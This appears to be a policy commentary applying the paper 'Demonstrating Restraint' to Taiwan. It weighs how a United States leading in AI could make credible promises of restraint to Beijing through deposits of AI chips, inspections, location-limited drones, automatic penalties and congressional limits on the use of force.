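*Demonstrating Restraint* looks for ways a United States far ahead in AI could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival. Applying its proposals to Taiwan is an extrapolation, but Taiwan is an easier case in one respect. In the paper's model, a penalty for breaking a promise works only if it is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain by breaking the promise. Hardly any penalty could outweigh the gains from dominating the world. Washington would gain far less from Taiwan's formal independence, so a smaller penalty might be enough.

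Changes of president are a more serious problem. In the model, a rival holds back only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is no higher than the loss from an early war divided by the loss from waiting and being wrong. With the numbers in the first row of the table above, that limit is 20 / 40, or 50 percent. Suppose Beijing thought each presidential election had an independent 20 percent chance of bringing in someone who would back Taiwan's permanent separation. The chance of at least one such president would be 20 percent over one election but 59 percent over four, which is above the limit. So even a sincere president might fail to reassure Beijing if it expected the American lead to last sixteen years. Beijing would have much less to fear if it expected to catch up within four.

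A president could stake his reputation on a promise never to recognize Taiwan, and he would lose nothing by it if he meant it. But voters may not care if he breaks it. Yoder cites experiments in which voters punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish broken assurances at all. Allies might object more strongly, but only if they disliked the change of policy and had other partners to turn to.

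A president's promise of restraint would not bind the next president. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the president alone decides which foreign states to recognize, so a law against recognizing Taiwan would probably not survive a challenge. Even a treaty might not last. Carter ended the US defence treaty with Taiwan by giving notice. A promise to limit arms sales would also have to comply with the Taiwan Relations Act, which requires Washington to make defensive arms available.

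*Demonstrating Restraint* suggests backing promises of restraint by giving Congress more say over the use of force. Such a law would outlast the president who signed it and could make a surprise American attack on China less likely. But it would not cover recognition of Taiwan or arms sales to it, and Congress has often wanted to do more for Taiwan than presidents have.

The paper argues that Washington could not show that it means well by giving up something valuable now, such as the missiles it has stationed in Japan. A government that secretly meant to exploit its lead would have even more reason than a restrained one to avoid an early war, so it would make the same concession. Trump's delay of the $14 billion arms package raises the same doubt. Beijing cannot tell whether he accepts Taiwan's present status or is waiting for a better moment, and his successor could release the weapons.

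**Costs paid in instalments.** Washington could instead commit to regular payments, such as funding Chinese inspections of American missile bases in Japan. An aggressive government would make these payments too, for the same reason. Inspectors could also check arms deliveries, but they would learn nothing about a coming decision on Taiwan's status. The inspections might still be useful, because a new president who cancelled them would give Beijing some warning that policy had changed.

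**Deposits.** A government can also make its promise more believable by putting up something valuable that it loses only if it breaks its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* proposes housing American AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them, while American companies kept using them remotely. Recognition of Taiwan would be a clear trigger for seizure because it is public. Arms sales would be harder to cover because the two sides would have to agree on which weapons, spare parts and software updates counted.

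A deposit would be the costly signal most likely to survive an election, since a new president would also lose the chips if he broke the promise. But if AI made America much richer, he might not mind losing them, and a strong enough military might be able to take them back. The paper describes the idea as far outside normal policy. The United States would also have to decide whether it should lose its chips if Taipei declared independence without American consent.

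The most ambitious proposals, which the paper calls foreclosure guarantees, would make certain acts impossible. One version calls for AI systems that could not, or would not, help attack another country. Beijing would have to verify how those systems behaved and confirm that no secret ones existed, and the guarantee would have to cover every later system. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

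Developers could take a smaller step by writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. This would settle nothing about Taiwan, because Beijing and Taipei disagree about whose sovereignty is at stake. The paper cites the Shanghai Communiqué as an American pledge to respect sovereignty, but in it Washington only acknowledged the Chinese position on Taiwan.

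Such guarantees are better suited to weapons. The paper discusses "active shields", which could fire only after an attack, and simpler limits based on location. Washington could sell Taiwan drones that shut down if they crossed into mainland airspace. A drone can determine where it is much more easily than who started a war, so a location limit would be harder to fool. The limit could last beyond one presidency if neither Washington nor Taipei could remove it with a software update, though Beijing would need some way to verify this.

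Even if limits on where drones can fire meant they could only sink an invasion fleet, they could still protect a newly independent Taiwan, and no technical device can stop an American president from recognizing Taiwan as a country.

**Automatic penalties.** The paper also considers penalties that take effect without a new decision, such as a switch that cuts power to military data centres after an American first strike. Its precedent is the 2015 agreement with Iran, under which a complaint of serious violations would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop them. In a version for Taiwan, China could withdraw some of the missiles aimed at the island, on the understanding that they would return if Washington recognized Taiwan or sold it certain long-range weapons. This would meet part of Kuo and colleagues' objection, because Beijing would be giving something too, and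 a new American president would inherit the penalty. But China could move mobile missiles back whenever it liked.

Washington cannot guarantee Taiwan's legal status by itself. The firmest existing guarantee is Taiwan's own procedure for amending its constitution, which does not depend on who is president of the United States or on whether America leads in AI. But the procedure does not prevent Taipei from taking symbolic steps or Washington from recognizing Taiwan under its existing constitution, so American promises would be most useful if they covered both.
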